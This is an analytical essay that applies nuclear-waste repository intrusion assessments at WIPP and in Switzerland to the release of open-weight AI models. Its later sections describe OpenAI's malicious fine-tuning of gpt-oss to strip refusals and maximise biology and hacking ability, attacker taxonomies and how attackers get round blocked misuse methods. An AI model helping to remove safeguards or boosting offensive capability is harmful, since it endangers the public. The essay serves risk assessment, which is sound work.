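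Oil drilling will not continue at either pace for 10,000 years, because the oil will run out. As a prediction, the official rate is probably too low for the next few decades and far too high for the millennia after that. Its advantage is that DOE and its critics can both calculate it from public records and get the same answer.

### From a drilling rate to a number of intrusions

If boreholes occur independently and at random, at a constant average rate, the number that hit the waste follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* hits is

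P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

where *m* is the average number of hits. For the 1996 application, DOE calculated a probability of 0.0041 that no borehole would enter a waste panel in 10,000 years. The most likely number was five, with a probability of 0.1715, and the highest number DOE gave was 14, with a probability of 0.0011.

The first of these figures is enough to recover the average. With *k* = 0 the formula reduces to e^(−m), which equals 0.0041 when *m* is about 5.5. That value of *m* also gives 0.171 for five hits and 0.0011 for 14, which agrees with DOE's figures. At 46.8 boreholes per square kilometre, an average of 5.5 hits corresponds to a target area of about 0.12 square kilometres, or 12 hectares.

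If nothing else changes, the average rises in proportion to the drilling rate. At the 2023 rate it is 5.5 × 141.6/46.8, or about 16.6.

| Drilling rate | Average number of intrusions | Chance of no intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 46.8 (1996) | 5.5 | 4 in 1,000 |
| 67.3 (2012) | 7.9 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 141.6 (2023) | 16.6 | 6 in 100 million |
| 153.4 (2024) | 18.0 | 1.5 in 100 million |

The last three rows are illustrative because they assume that the size of the target and everything else are the same as in 1996. The second row can be checked against Van Luik and colleagues, who report an average of eight intrusions at about that rate. The figures in the last two rows are probably too low because DOE has since added panels, and more boreholes would hit a larger repository.

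So even in 1996, DOE expected people to drill into the waste several times. The chance that nobody would was already so small that its later fall by a factor of tens of thousands did not matter. The important quantity was how much radioactivity each hole would release.

### Why the result survives

A drill that goes through the waste can bring radioactivity up in several ways. The bit cuts out some waste, and the drilling fluid wears away more from the sides of the hole and carries it to the surface. Corroding steel drums give off gas, and its pressure can push loose waste or contaminated brine up the hole. Brine can also seep into a water-bearing layer above the salt and travel slowly to the edge of the site, but this adds very little to the total release.

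Each hole disturbs only a tiny part of the repository. Most companies near WIPP drill through the salt with a bit 12¼ inches (31 centimetres) across, which cuts out a circle of about 0.08 square metres. That is less than a millionth of a 12-hectare target, and 17 such holes would remove about a hundred-thousandth. The erosion, gas and brine make the actual release larger than what the bit cuts out.

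EPA measures releases in units based on its legal limit. Over 10,000 years, the chance of releases exceeding one unit must be less than one in ten, and the chance of their exceeding ten units must be less than one in a thousand. In 2025 the agency reviewed DOE's request to use two replacement panels, 11 and 12. It ran its own calculation with the drilling rate of 153.4 instead of relying on DOE's, which used older drilling data.

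| Assessment | Release with a 1-in-10 chance of being exceeded (limit 1) | Release with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| DOE, 2019 | 0.0685 | 0.7505 |
| DOE, 12 panels | 0.0610 | 0.5436 |
| EPA, review of the 2019 application | 0.1669 | 1.766 |
| EPA, 12 panels, 2024 drilling rate | 0.2588 | 1.967 |

Releases also stayed below both limits in EPA's own run, which settled the agency's concerns about the inputs. EPA therefore found a reasonable expectation that the enlarged repository will comply and approved the two panels on 31 July 2025. It made no decision on the seven further panels.

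The EPA run does not isolate the effect of drilling, because the agency also corrected DOE's figures for how well plutonium dissolves in brine, how drillers plug their holes and how much steel is in the repository. The third row already includes most of the chemical corrections. EPA attributes the increase between the third and fourth rows mainly to the higher drilling rate and the smaller steel surface, which uses up less brine as it corrodes.

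The safety case still holds, but with a smaller margin. At the one-in-ten level, DOE's 2019 result was about a fifteenth of the limit, and EPA's latest is about a quarter. A very rough estimate assumes that releases rise in proportion to the drilling rate. On that assumption, if the 2023 boom continued for the full 100-year averaging period, the resulting rate of 508 would bring the release to about 0.86, just under the limit.

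EPA was willing to redo the calculation, which is one of the strengths of this case. Another example concerns pockets of pressurised brine under the repository, which a borehole could connect to the waste. In its first application, DOE put the chance of a borehole hitting one at 8%. EPA made DOE test values from 1% to 60%, and the higher values had no significant effect on the result. EPA later rejected a new DOE estimate and substituted its own.

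The next full test should be DOE's fifth application for recertification. EPA allowed up to two years and eight months extra to resolve outstanding questions, which moved the deadline to 26 November 2026. As of 29 September, EPA's *WIPP News* still listed the application as expected. New Mexico officials are also moving to revoke the site's hazardous-waste permit, according to ABC News' *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab* (2026). A state can apply this pressure only while a repository has an operator that needs a permit.

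### Assuming the borehole

Other countries calculate what would happen if somebody drilled into the waste, using a stylised scenario instead of a drilling rate. The IAEA supported this approach in its HIDRA project, where specialists from different countries worked on how to choose such scenarios and how to make intrusion less likely or less harmful.

Nagra, the organisation responsible for Switzerland's radioactive waste, applied in November 2024 for a licence to build a repository in clay rock at Nördlich Lägern. *Considerations of Future Human Actions for a Deep Geological Repository in Switzerland* (Wuest, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) explains that the region has no significant oil, gas, salt or minerals at or below the depth of the repository, so there is little reason to drill there. The canisters for high-level waste are also very small targets for a drill.

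Nagra nevertheless assumes that a borehole hits the waste between 100 and 50,000 years after closure. It then calculates the dose to people in the region, using pessimistic values and a route to the surface that Wuest and colleagues themselves call unrealistic. Strontium-90 and caesium-137 are among the important isotopes if the borehole is drilled early, while long-lived isotopes such as iodine-129 dominate later. All the calculated doses are below the regulatory limit. As Swiss rules allow, the calculation leaves out the drilling crew, although they would be closest to the waste.

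An oil boom could not change this result, because the calculation does not use a drilling rate. But a stylised scenario does not estimate how often the event would happen, and its usefulness depends on which event is chosen. If Nagra has overlooked a worse kind of intrusion, pessimistic values for a borehole will not make up for the omission.

### Removing the oil

DOE could also try to reduce the motive for drilling at WIPP. In 1982 consultants suggested that companies extract the oil and gas under the site by drilling at an angle from its outer zone, well away from the waste. They wanted to avoid the economic loss of putting the deposits out of reach. Van Luik and his co-authors revived the idea in 2015 as a safety measure. If the oil is gone, people have less reason to drill through the repository later, and a future company that drills one hole and finds little will probably not drill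 more.

Companies already drill under one section of the site. When the government took over the land, it left the existing oil leases there in force because it had judged that production would not harm the repository. DOE therefore controls the ground in that section only down to 6,000 feet. Companies start their wells outside the boundary and turn them sideways below that depth.

Van Luik and colleagues stress that the proposal is not DOE's preferred option, that several issues remain unresolved, and that WIPP does not need it to comply. DOE would get almost no credit for it under the regulation. The drilling rate is an average over the whole basin, so emptying the oil field under the repository would not lower the official rate, and the extra wells would raise it slightly. The measure could make the site safer without improving the number that EPA checks. A standard formula prevents an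 operator from choosing convenient assumptions, but it can also remove the incentive to do something useful.

Even then, the first future driller would have to drill through the salt to discover that the oil was gone, and the potash would still be there.

### People who want what is inside

These assessments consider only people who drill into the waste by accident. 40 CFR 194.33 gives no reason for excluding people who seek out the waste, but waste specialists usually offer two. The first is that a society that knowingly digs up waste is responsible for its own decision, and the present generation cannot protect it from that. The second is that no depth or barrier would stop a society with mining equipment and a strong wish to get in. Every site would therefore fail a test that included such people, and the test would not help anyone choose between sites.

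The argument from responsibility is incomplete, because the people who dig may expose neighbours who had no say. The practical argument is better, at least while hardly anyone wants the waste, but what counts as waste can change quickly. In April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, a part of DOE, decided to dilute 34 tonnes of surplus plutonium and bury it at WIPP. In May 2025 a presidential order halted most of that programme so that companies could use the plutonium as reactor fuel.

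The drilling rule excludes deliberate intruders, who matter most for released model weights. A user can also be an accidental intruder, by fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakening its safeguards. A developer could study that case much as DOE studies drilling, by looking at common fine-tuning methods and measuring how much they weaken the safeguards. Emptying an oil field would remove a reason to drill, but no similar step would stop someone who strips out safeguards on purpose, because what that person wants is in the model itself.

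The Poisson calculation also fails for people who strip safeguards from models. It requires intrusions to be independent, as they are when one oil company's borehole does not make the next company's easier. But people who strip safeguards publish their methods and often the stripped model, so one success can serve thousands of others who could not have done it themselves. Counting attempts would also add little, because so many stripped models already exist that a developer can assume somebody will try.

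WIPP can tolerate a tripled drilling rate because a borehole brings up only a minute share of the waste and leaves the rest in the salt. By contrast, a person who removes a model's safeguards gets everything the model can do and can copy the result. The first successful intrusion may therefore cause most of the harm, whereas WIPP's assessment allows for a dozen or more intrusions.

Assuming that technology will not change is also riskier for models. At WIPP, drilling tripled and horizontal wells became the norm within 27 years, less than 0.3% of the period that the safety case covers, even though the rock had not changed. DOE could adjust because each recertification application updates the assumptions and the site will stay open for decades. Once a model is released, an updated assessment comes too late to change the copies people already have.

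A developer would do better to follow the Swiss approach and assume that the intrusion happens. But the scenario would have to involve a skilled intruder who knows what is in the model and is trying to get it.

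## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss before release

Before OpenAI published the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers made a version that no longer refused harmful requests, trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and measured what it could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. The test assumes a skilled intruder who wants what is inside, a kind of intruder that WIPP's drilling rule leaves out.

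### The purpose of the attack

Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI see a basic flaw in this approach because it tests the model as released, while a determined attacker will modify it first. They wanted to find the upper limit of misuse so that OpenAI could consider it when deciding whether to release gpt-oss.

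The test's threshold was "High" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rules for severe risks. A model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. The framework also tracks cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but the team left self-improvement out of the test because gpt-oss was far below High in that category and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

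The imagined attacker has technical expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The main obstacle is skill rather than money. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours. If a chip-hour costs $2, that is about $4.2 million. The attacker could afford this, but not many failed runs as well.

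The team compared the modified model with o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025 that the company had already judged to be below High. If the modified gpt-oss scored lower than o3, it was presumably below High as well. The team also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to see whether gpt-oss would add anything to what people could already download.

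### The scores

Most of the biology tests use harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, such as finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. In the hacking tests, the model solves contest puzzles by breaking into deliberately flawed software, and it also attacks small simulated networks.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models of the time | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
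| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference | Above the baseline of about 20% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
| Errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher | Below a strong expert (36.4%) |
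| Four outside biology tests, average | About equal | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 | No comparison |
| Professional hacking puzzles | 3 points lower | No comparison | No baseline |
| Simulated networks, without hints | Both 0% | No comparison | No baseline |

The modified model stayed below o3 on most tests and scored only slightly higher than the open models in biology. The closest result was on tacit knowledge, where the modified model is a point ahead of o3 in OpenAI's paper but behind it in the model card. The paper's figures come from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss and the card's from the final one, so a gap this small means little.

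Malicious fine-tuning made a large difference in biology but almost none in hacking. The difference in biology arose partly because the original model had refused many of the most sensitive questions. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and it failed them mostly because of general mistakes, such as waiting on slow commands or abandoning promising approaches too soon.

OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools, which makes gpt-oss look more capable relative to them than it was. This strengthens the finding that the release added little, but it also means the test did not measure the worst case for the models already in circulation.

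Timing also helped OpenAI conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art, because the company relied on Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which came out partway through the assessment. Some weeks earlier, the main competing model would have been DeepSeek R1-0528, and the same scores would have looked less reassuring.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the modified model had not reached High in either subject. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to publish. They judged the added biological risk to be small but not zero.

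### The outside review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. Seventeen of the 22 came from METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models. METR (2025) considers five of its six most urgent points settled and the sixth partly settled.

The review was narrow because OpenAI considered only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days and did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over METR's published account, and METR removed one passage at OpenAI's request.

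It remains partly unclear where High begins. OpenAI told METR that it had fixed internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or explain the reasoning behind them. The modified gpt-oss probably fell only slightly short of High. METR describes o3 as close to High, since it had already beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests, and the modified gpt-oss was not far behind o3. At WIPP, anyone can compare the calculated releases with EPA's limits and see the margin shrink. Outsiders can't do the same for gpt-oss, because they know that the model fell short of High but not where the threshold is.

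### Open models in late 2026

The result is now out of date, because someone looking for a dangerous open model in late 2026 would not start with gpt-oss. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general capability, on which gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and o3, the closed model OpenAI used for comparison, scores 147.3. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores 148.2, and Kimi K2.6 from April scores 151.6. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but within six months of the gpt-oss release people could download a model roughly as capable as o3.

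Open models have also become much better at hacking. No model in OpenAI's 2025 tests got through a simulated network unaided. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a different, longer test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to TechInformed, the open-weight model Kimi K3 typically reached step 17. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model in June, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network has no active defenders, so a real one could be harder. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar jump on another long test. Every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on it at the end of 2025, and Kimi K3 now solves some of its tasks.

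The best current measure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026), puts GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

Estimates for general capability vary more. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months, while in April the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Part of the difference is due to the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to the tests they can see. None of these figures is specific to biology, and UK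 AISI warns against applying its own result to other subjects.

### A borehole and an opponent

In its malicious fine-tuning test, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards and asked how bad the consequences would be. Nagra does the same in its borehole scenario, where it assumes that a drill hits the waste. Neither estimates how likely the event is.

Nagra's driller, however, does not know the waste is there. The width of the hole, the contents of a canister and the movement of groundwater limit what can go wrong, so Nagra can choose a pessimistic value for each unknown and expect the real dose to be lower. The attacker in OpenAI's test picks whichever method works best. Nobody knows which method that is, so the team had to search for it instead of assuming a pessimistic value.

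A worst case found by searching is weaker than it sounds. Let *c(m)* be the model's score when an attacker uses method *m*, and let *M(t)* be all the methods that attackers know and can afford at time *t*. Then the extractable capability is

E(t) = the largest c(m) for any m in M(t)

OpenAI tried only some of the methods in *M*(2025), so its best score is at most *E*(2025). The score is therefore a lower limit on what an attacker could have achieved in 2025. OpenAI writes in its model card that its hacking scores "likely represent lower bounds" on the model's capability. Attackers seldom forget a method, and computing tends to get cheaper, so *M(t)* grows and *E(t)* can rise but not fall. The 2025 score thus becomes less informative about each later year.

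OpenAI's test produces benchmark scores, and there is no accepted way to convert a score on laboratory protocols into expected casualties. Nagra, by contrast, calculates a radiation dose, which a regulator can compare with a legal limit set to protect people.

### Later gains from the same weights

Like WIPP's assessment, OpenAI's test held technology constant. A regulation requires this at WIPP, whereas OpenAI's team had only the methods, tools and prices of summer 2025 to work with.

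Two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, provide unusually clear evidence of what better training can add. They share a base model, the product of the first and usually most expensive stage of training. According to *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's page for the newer model, every improvement came from the later stages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding software flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2 | 84.5 |
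| Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| Exploiting flaws, tasks solved out of 869 (ExploitGym, six hours each) | 39 | 130 |
| Long tasks at a computer's command line (Terminal Bench 3.0) | 4.6 | 28.3 |

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and Epoch AI had tested its successor by mid-October, so these gains took about four months at most. They overstate what a test like OpenAI's would have missed, because nobody had tuned GLM-5.2 for attack, and a determined effort in June might have found part of the improvement. But Z.ai, the developer, writes that hacking ability developed faster than it expected, which suggests that even Z.ai would not have found all of the improvement.

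More computing can improve a model's performance without further training. Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex could handle, based on the time a human would need. The Decoder reports that this length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the model could process ten million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of two million.

Extra computing does not always pay off. Wallace and colleagues let many copies of gpt-oss vote on the answers to biology questions, and the scores did not improve. Repeated attempts at hacking puzzles looked more useful. The team fitted this curve to the results:

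success after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds. α would be 1 if attempts were independent, and is lower if they tend to fail for the same reasons. From the curve, the team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Needing that many attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but not someone searching public code for flaws. If computing became ten times cheaper, 367 attempts would cost as much as about 37 did in 2025.

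Prices for a given level of ability have been falling faster than that. UK AISI compared the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability released five months later. On tasks that both solved reliably, it paid $12.50 per task for Claude and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek. These are list prices for two different models, so they do not show that any one model became 45 times cheaper to run.

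The software around a model also matters because it lets the model use tools, keep track of its work and divide up a task. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues find that the choice of software sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model. The OpenAI team used simple software and gives this as one reason its test may have fallen short of the maximum.

Attackers may also need less skill. The PostTrainBench benchmark measures how well AI agents can carry out the later stages of training another model. Clark reports in *ImportAI 449* that scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 in about six months, compared with 51.1% for conventionally tuned models. Z.ai reports a score of 39.8 for GLM-5.3, using slightly different checks against cheating. GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, so attackers can now download some of the expertise that OpenAI's hypothetical attacker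 needed.

These gains may not matter much for gpt-oss, because anyone with better methods would apply them to a better model. They matter most for a model that is among the strongest available at release and narrowly passes its test.

### How long the developer's lead lasts

OpenAI was a much stronger attacker than almost anyone who would download gpt-oss. It used its best internal training methods and biology data that outsiders did not have. The High threshold in biology concerns help to novices, and assembling some of that data took more expertise than a novice has. If OpenAI could not get the model to the High threshold, a small group with rented computers probably could not have either.

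This is a good answer for most attackers in 2025, but weaker for governments and large companies. METR also points out that the test didn't cover a case in which a biology start-up heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result. Other people would then get the new abilities without paying for them or knowing how to produce them. The OpenAI team also didn't use everything it could have. Its training sets were fairly small, and the hacking set contained no real, previously unknown software flaws.

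The developer's lead is also temporary. Kimi K2.5 matched o3 on Epoch AI's index nine months after o3 came out. If outsiders catch up with a leading laboratory's training methods at about the same speed, OpenAI's test accounted for what well-funded attackers could do until roughly May 2026. This estimate is crude because a model's score depends on much more than training methods.

In August 2025 OpenAI could therefore claim that a highly skilled team, using that summer's methods, had failed to bring gpt-oss-120b up to High in biology or cybersecurity. This estimate was a sound reason to expect no great increase in danger soon after release, and much better evidence than a count of refusals. It could not set a permanent limit on the model's danger, because no number of failed attacks rules out a better one. A single version that reached High, however, would have settled the matter. *Toward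 a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger telling the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous, but not that it is safe.

A developer could include a time limit in its claim by publishing the threshold, the measured score and an allowance for progress over a stated period. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for one year, which would be too short for an open release. Z.ai's results suggest that hacking scores can more than double in even a few months. The developer could also repeat the attack on the same weights every year with newer methods. A bad result would give defenders a warning and show how much the original test had missed.

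## Lists of possible futures for repositories and for released models

OpenAI's test covered one future for gpt-oss, in which a skilled team modifies the model soon after release. A safety case has to cover many futures. To choose them, repository teams list everything that might affect the site, cut the list down, and build a handful of scenarios from what is left. This method only partly works for released models, because an attacker can choose whatever the team left out.

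### From a catalogue to a few scenarios

Specialists call the entries in such a catalogue features, events and processes. A feature is something present at the site, such as a fault in the rock. An event, such as an earthquake, happens at a particular time, while a process, such as corrosion, continues over a long period. According to the Department of Energy's *Appendix SCR-2019 Feature, Event, and Process Screening for PA* (2019), the WIPP catalogue has 245 entries. It grew out of the Swedish nuclear regulator's 1993 list, which drew on lists from other countries. DOE drops an entry if the regulations exclude it, it is too improbable, or its effect on releases would be negligible or beneficial.

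The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope of performance assessments* lets DOE leave out, as too improbable, anything with less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring over 10,000 years, an average of one in 100 million per year. DOE must document its reason for every omission. The Czech threshold is ten times as high, at one in ten million per year.

The threshold applies to each entry separately, so small chances can add up. If a team dropped a hundred independent events, each just under the threshold, the chance that at least one would happen would be about 1% (1 − 0.9999^100). A team could also split one likely event into many narrow ones that each fall below the threshold, which is one reason to require teams to document what they drop.

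Good evidence for these probabilities is scarce. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Methods for Safety Assessment of Geological Disposal Facilities for Radioactive Waste* (2012) mentions earthquake statistics and destructive tests of sample canisters, but notes that many figures are expert judgements. Sometimes the regulator sets the number. DOE must assume a one-in-100 chance per century that somebody mines the minerals at WIPP, or 63% over 10,000 years.

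The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Scenario Development Workshop Synopsis* (2016) describes how teams in different countries use a catalogue to develop scenarios. The teams first describe the site and the purpose of each barrier, set out how they expect the repository to evolve, and look for anything that could weaken a barrier. Then they check the result against the catalogue for gaps. In an earlier review, the agency doubted that anyone had ever built scenarios purely by combining catalogue entries.

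Most countries sort the resulting scenarios into four classes:

| Class | Example | Usual limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal evolution | The barriers age as designers expect | A dose limit |
| Less likely variants | A canister fails early | A higher dose limit or a risk limit |
| What-if cases | Canisters collapse under a load they should withstand | None |
| Human intrusion | Somebody drills into the waste | Varies by country |

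An exploration borehole, entry 1.4.04 in the Canadian catalogue, passed through all these steps. The Canadian design relies on about 500 metres of rock to isolate the waste from the surface, so the team looked for entries that could breach that rock and found the borehole, a meteorite impact and a mine. It dropped the meteorite as too improbable, because the repository is deep and covers only about six square kilometres. It dropped the mine because it assumed there were no valuable minerals nearby, and because miners would probably drill exploratory holes first. The team also considered the borehole very unlikely, but included it in a scenario for disruptive events.

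Nobody can prove that a catalogue is complete, and even its familiar entries can turn out to be wrong. In 2019, more than 20 years after its first application, DOE changed four of its screening decisions as part of a periodic EPA review. DOE had dismissed as insignificant the gas produced when radiation splits the water in brine, but new analysis showed that this adds noticeably to the gas in the repository, so DOE included it in the calculation. DOE also stopped modelling the mechanical breakdown of the barriers that close off each panel, because the barriers are now made of salt.

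### Describing the attacker

The closest thing to a catalogue of possible futures for released models is a classification of potential attackers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, which James Zhang submitted as a master's project at Tsinghua University in June 2026, classifies them by six attributes. It covers hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

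| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Types prompts into an existing service | Does what experts thought impossible |
| Knowledge of the subject | None of relevance | Mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a cluster of up to four | An institution of 100 or more |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available equipment | Large, purpose-built facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
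| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

The 29 tiers allow 12,500 profiles. One of Zhang's two worked examples is a radicalised graduate student in microbiology who works alone for several months with little money but has access to a university laboratory. The other is a group of five criminals with more money and technical skill, less knowledge of their target and about a week to work. The two need different tests, even though a developer might call both "moderately capable". Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps the student plan, and whether it fills gaps in the criminals' knowledge.

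Zhang took the attributes from earlier work on terrorism, weapons and cybersecurity. Some tiers rest on real cases. A study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe found that nearly all cost less than $50,000, while the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million in today's money on its sarin programme. The time tiers have weaker support, and Zhang calls the terrorism and hacking figures behind them proxies. Only 272 of 1,360 American terrorism cases had usable dates, and the hacking figures measure how long intruders stayed in a network before somebody noticed rather than how long they prepared.

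Zhang checked the scheme against 13 conditions from a standard method for building taxonomies and judged that it met them all. He did not have independent people classify the same attackers to see whether they agreed. That would be worth doing, because his own examples do not fit his tiers well. He puts the criminals, who rent their infrastructure, in the tier for people who own it, and the student, who has little experience beyond consumer AI services, in the tier for people who run their own models.

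The scheme would affect a release decision indirectly. Developers would describe the attackers they worry about in their safety policies, and report with each model how their tests reflected all six attributes. An outside body would audit this and keep a public register, with the attacker profiles filed before the results were known so that it would be harder to choose a weak imaginary attacker after seeing the scores. The scheme would also fill a gap, since some of the twelve developers whose policies Zhang surveyed describe no attacker at all, and major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published nothing on the subject. But Zhang does not say how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could fill in every profile and still not know whether to publish.

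### Altered models move between tiers

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, uses only four tiers of actor. Ordinary users rely on published tricks and ready-made tools. Skilled developers can alter a model with public tools and modest computing power. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agent software around it. Well-resourced actors have expertise, data and computing power comparable to the original developer's.

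Most importantly, the framework treats these tiers as connected. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users can then download it without knowing how the team did it.

This is a problem for Zhang's recommendation to match the attack in a test to the attacker's technical skill. A test for the lowest tier might use only clever prompts, while one for experts could include fine-tuning. That makes sense for a closed model, but it would underestimate what the lowest tier can do with an open one, because someone who can only write prompts can use a model that an expert has already altered. Tests of an open model for any tier should therefore start from a version with its safeguards removed.

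The largest open models need so much computing power that, according to the framework, their misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. That conclusion no longer holds if somebody hosts an altered copy and charges ordinary users for access, or compresses the model to run on cheaper machines.

### A short catalogue for a released model

A catalogue of events for a released model could start with these seven entries:

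| Entry | Usable frequency? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody strips out the safeguards | Yes, close to certain | This has already happened to many models |
| Harmless fine-tuning weakens the safeguards | Partly | Researchers can repeat common methods and count the failures |
| Somebody merges the model with another | Partly | Researchers can count public merges, but not private ones |
| Somebody connects new tools | Yes, but of little use | It is almost certain, but the gain in ability is unknown |
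| A new host offers an altered version | No | It depends on demand, prices and law enforcement |
| Defences get weaker | No | Budgets and policies change unpredictably |
| Defences get stronger | Partly | Past repair times for software flaws offer some guidance |

The most reliable frequency in the table is the one for accidental damage from fine-tuning for harmless purposes. People who fine-tune a model for customer service are not trying to defeat a safety assessment, so their past behaviour is a fair guide to what similar users will do. Even this figure would need regular updates as methods change.

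The events listed for released models can also be linked in ways that repository events seldom are. Repository teams can often drop a combination of unlikely events, because two independent events that each have a one in 1,000 chance have a one in a million chance of both happening. With a released model, the same person may remove the safeguards, add new tools and put it online, so multiplying the separate chances would badly underestimate the chance of all three.

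### Screening against an opponent

Leaving meteorite strikes out of the Canadian repository's assessment does not make them more likely, but attackers respond to defences. Suppose attackers know ten ways to misuse a model, and nine of them account for 9,999 of every 10,000 past attempts. The developer blocks those nine and ignores the tenth as too rare. Only one attempt in 10,000 would get through if attackers kept their old habits, but people whose usual method fails will try others, and the first to succeed with the tenth can tell everyone else. After the developer blocks the other nine, past attempts no longer show how common the tenth will be.

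This can happen even if attackers never see the list, since they will learn what still works by trial and error. Most of them do not need to be inventive either. Past frequencies may describe most attackers quite well, because many people use whatever is easiest to find. With open weights, though, one inventive person can change what is easiest to find.

Screening by probability therefore fails first, at least for deliberate misuse. Screening by regulation can't replace it. A rule could exclude deliberate misuse, just as WIPP's drilling rule excludes people who want the waste, but the assessment of a released model would then omit the main danger.

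Screening by consequence works better for released models. A developer can leave a method off the list if it would give an attacker nothing dangerous even when it worked perfectly, no matter who might choose it. This judgement can also go out of date, as DOE's did with the brine, and a correction would come too late for a model already released.

### Cases that need no probability

Repository specialists also study what-if cases, in which they assume that a barrier fails, without giving a cause or a probability, and calculate what happens next. The Canadian team assumed a severe failure of the sealed shaft, although it expected from its models that the shaft would hold. The French waste agency, Andra, assumed that all three of its repository's main safety functions worked far worse than expected at the same time. If the consequences are tolerable, the cause of the failure matters much less.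 The Nuclear Energy Agency describes such results as a counter-argument to the claim that a team has missed some "unknown unknowns".

This reply works well for a model's safeguards. A developer that assumes the safeguards are gone, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss for misuse, doesn't have to list the ways of removing them or guess which one an attacker will pick. Developers can use Zhang's taxonomy to fix the attacker's skill, money and time in advance, so that they run comparable cases.

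This approach works less well for what remains once the safeguards are gone. In a repository, the rock remains after the canister fails, and engineers can calculate how it will behave. A stripped model's limited abilities are the main protection, along with outside defences, but new tools and training methods can make the model more capable. A developer could add a second assumption, for example that hacking scores will double after release, as they did on one test between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Any such figure would be arbitrary, but outsiders could see it and argue for a higher one.

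Regulators also set no limits for what-if cases, because the failures in them are artificial, and they use these cases to supplement scenarios that do have limits. Because the removal of a released model's safeguards is not artificial, it belongs in the normal-evolution scenario under the repository specialists' classification, and a developer should have to meet a limit for it.

The Nuclear Energy Agency reports that repository teams sometimes set a scenario's probability to one, which is safe as long as the consequences are low. A developer can do the same for a model that is weak even with its safeguards removed, by assuming that misuse will happen and showing that little harm would follow. If the consequences are high, a repository team has to estimate the probability more carefully or model the consequences in more detail. A developer has no reliable way to estimate the probability of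 deliberate misuse, and only crude ways to model its consequences.

What-if cases alone are also a poor basis for weighing harm against the benefits of openness. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that such trade-offs require estimates of likelihood and severity, and that a capability score is only one input to those estimates. In the five fields they compared, including nuclear power and aviation, specialists combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. Touzet and colleagues want the same for AI but acknowledge that firm guarantees are hard to give for systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands.

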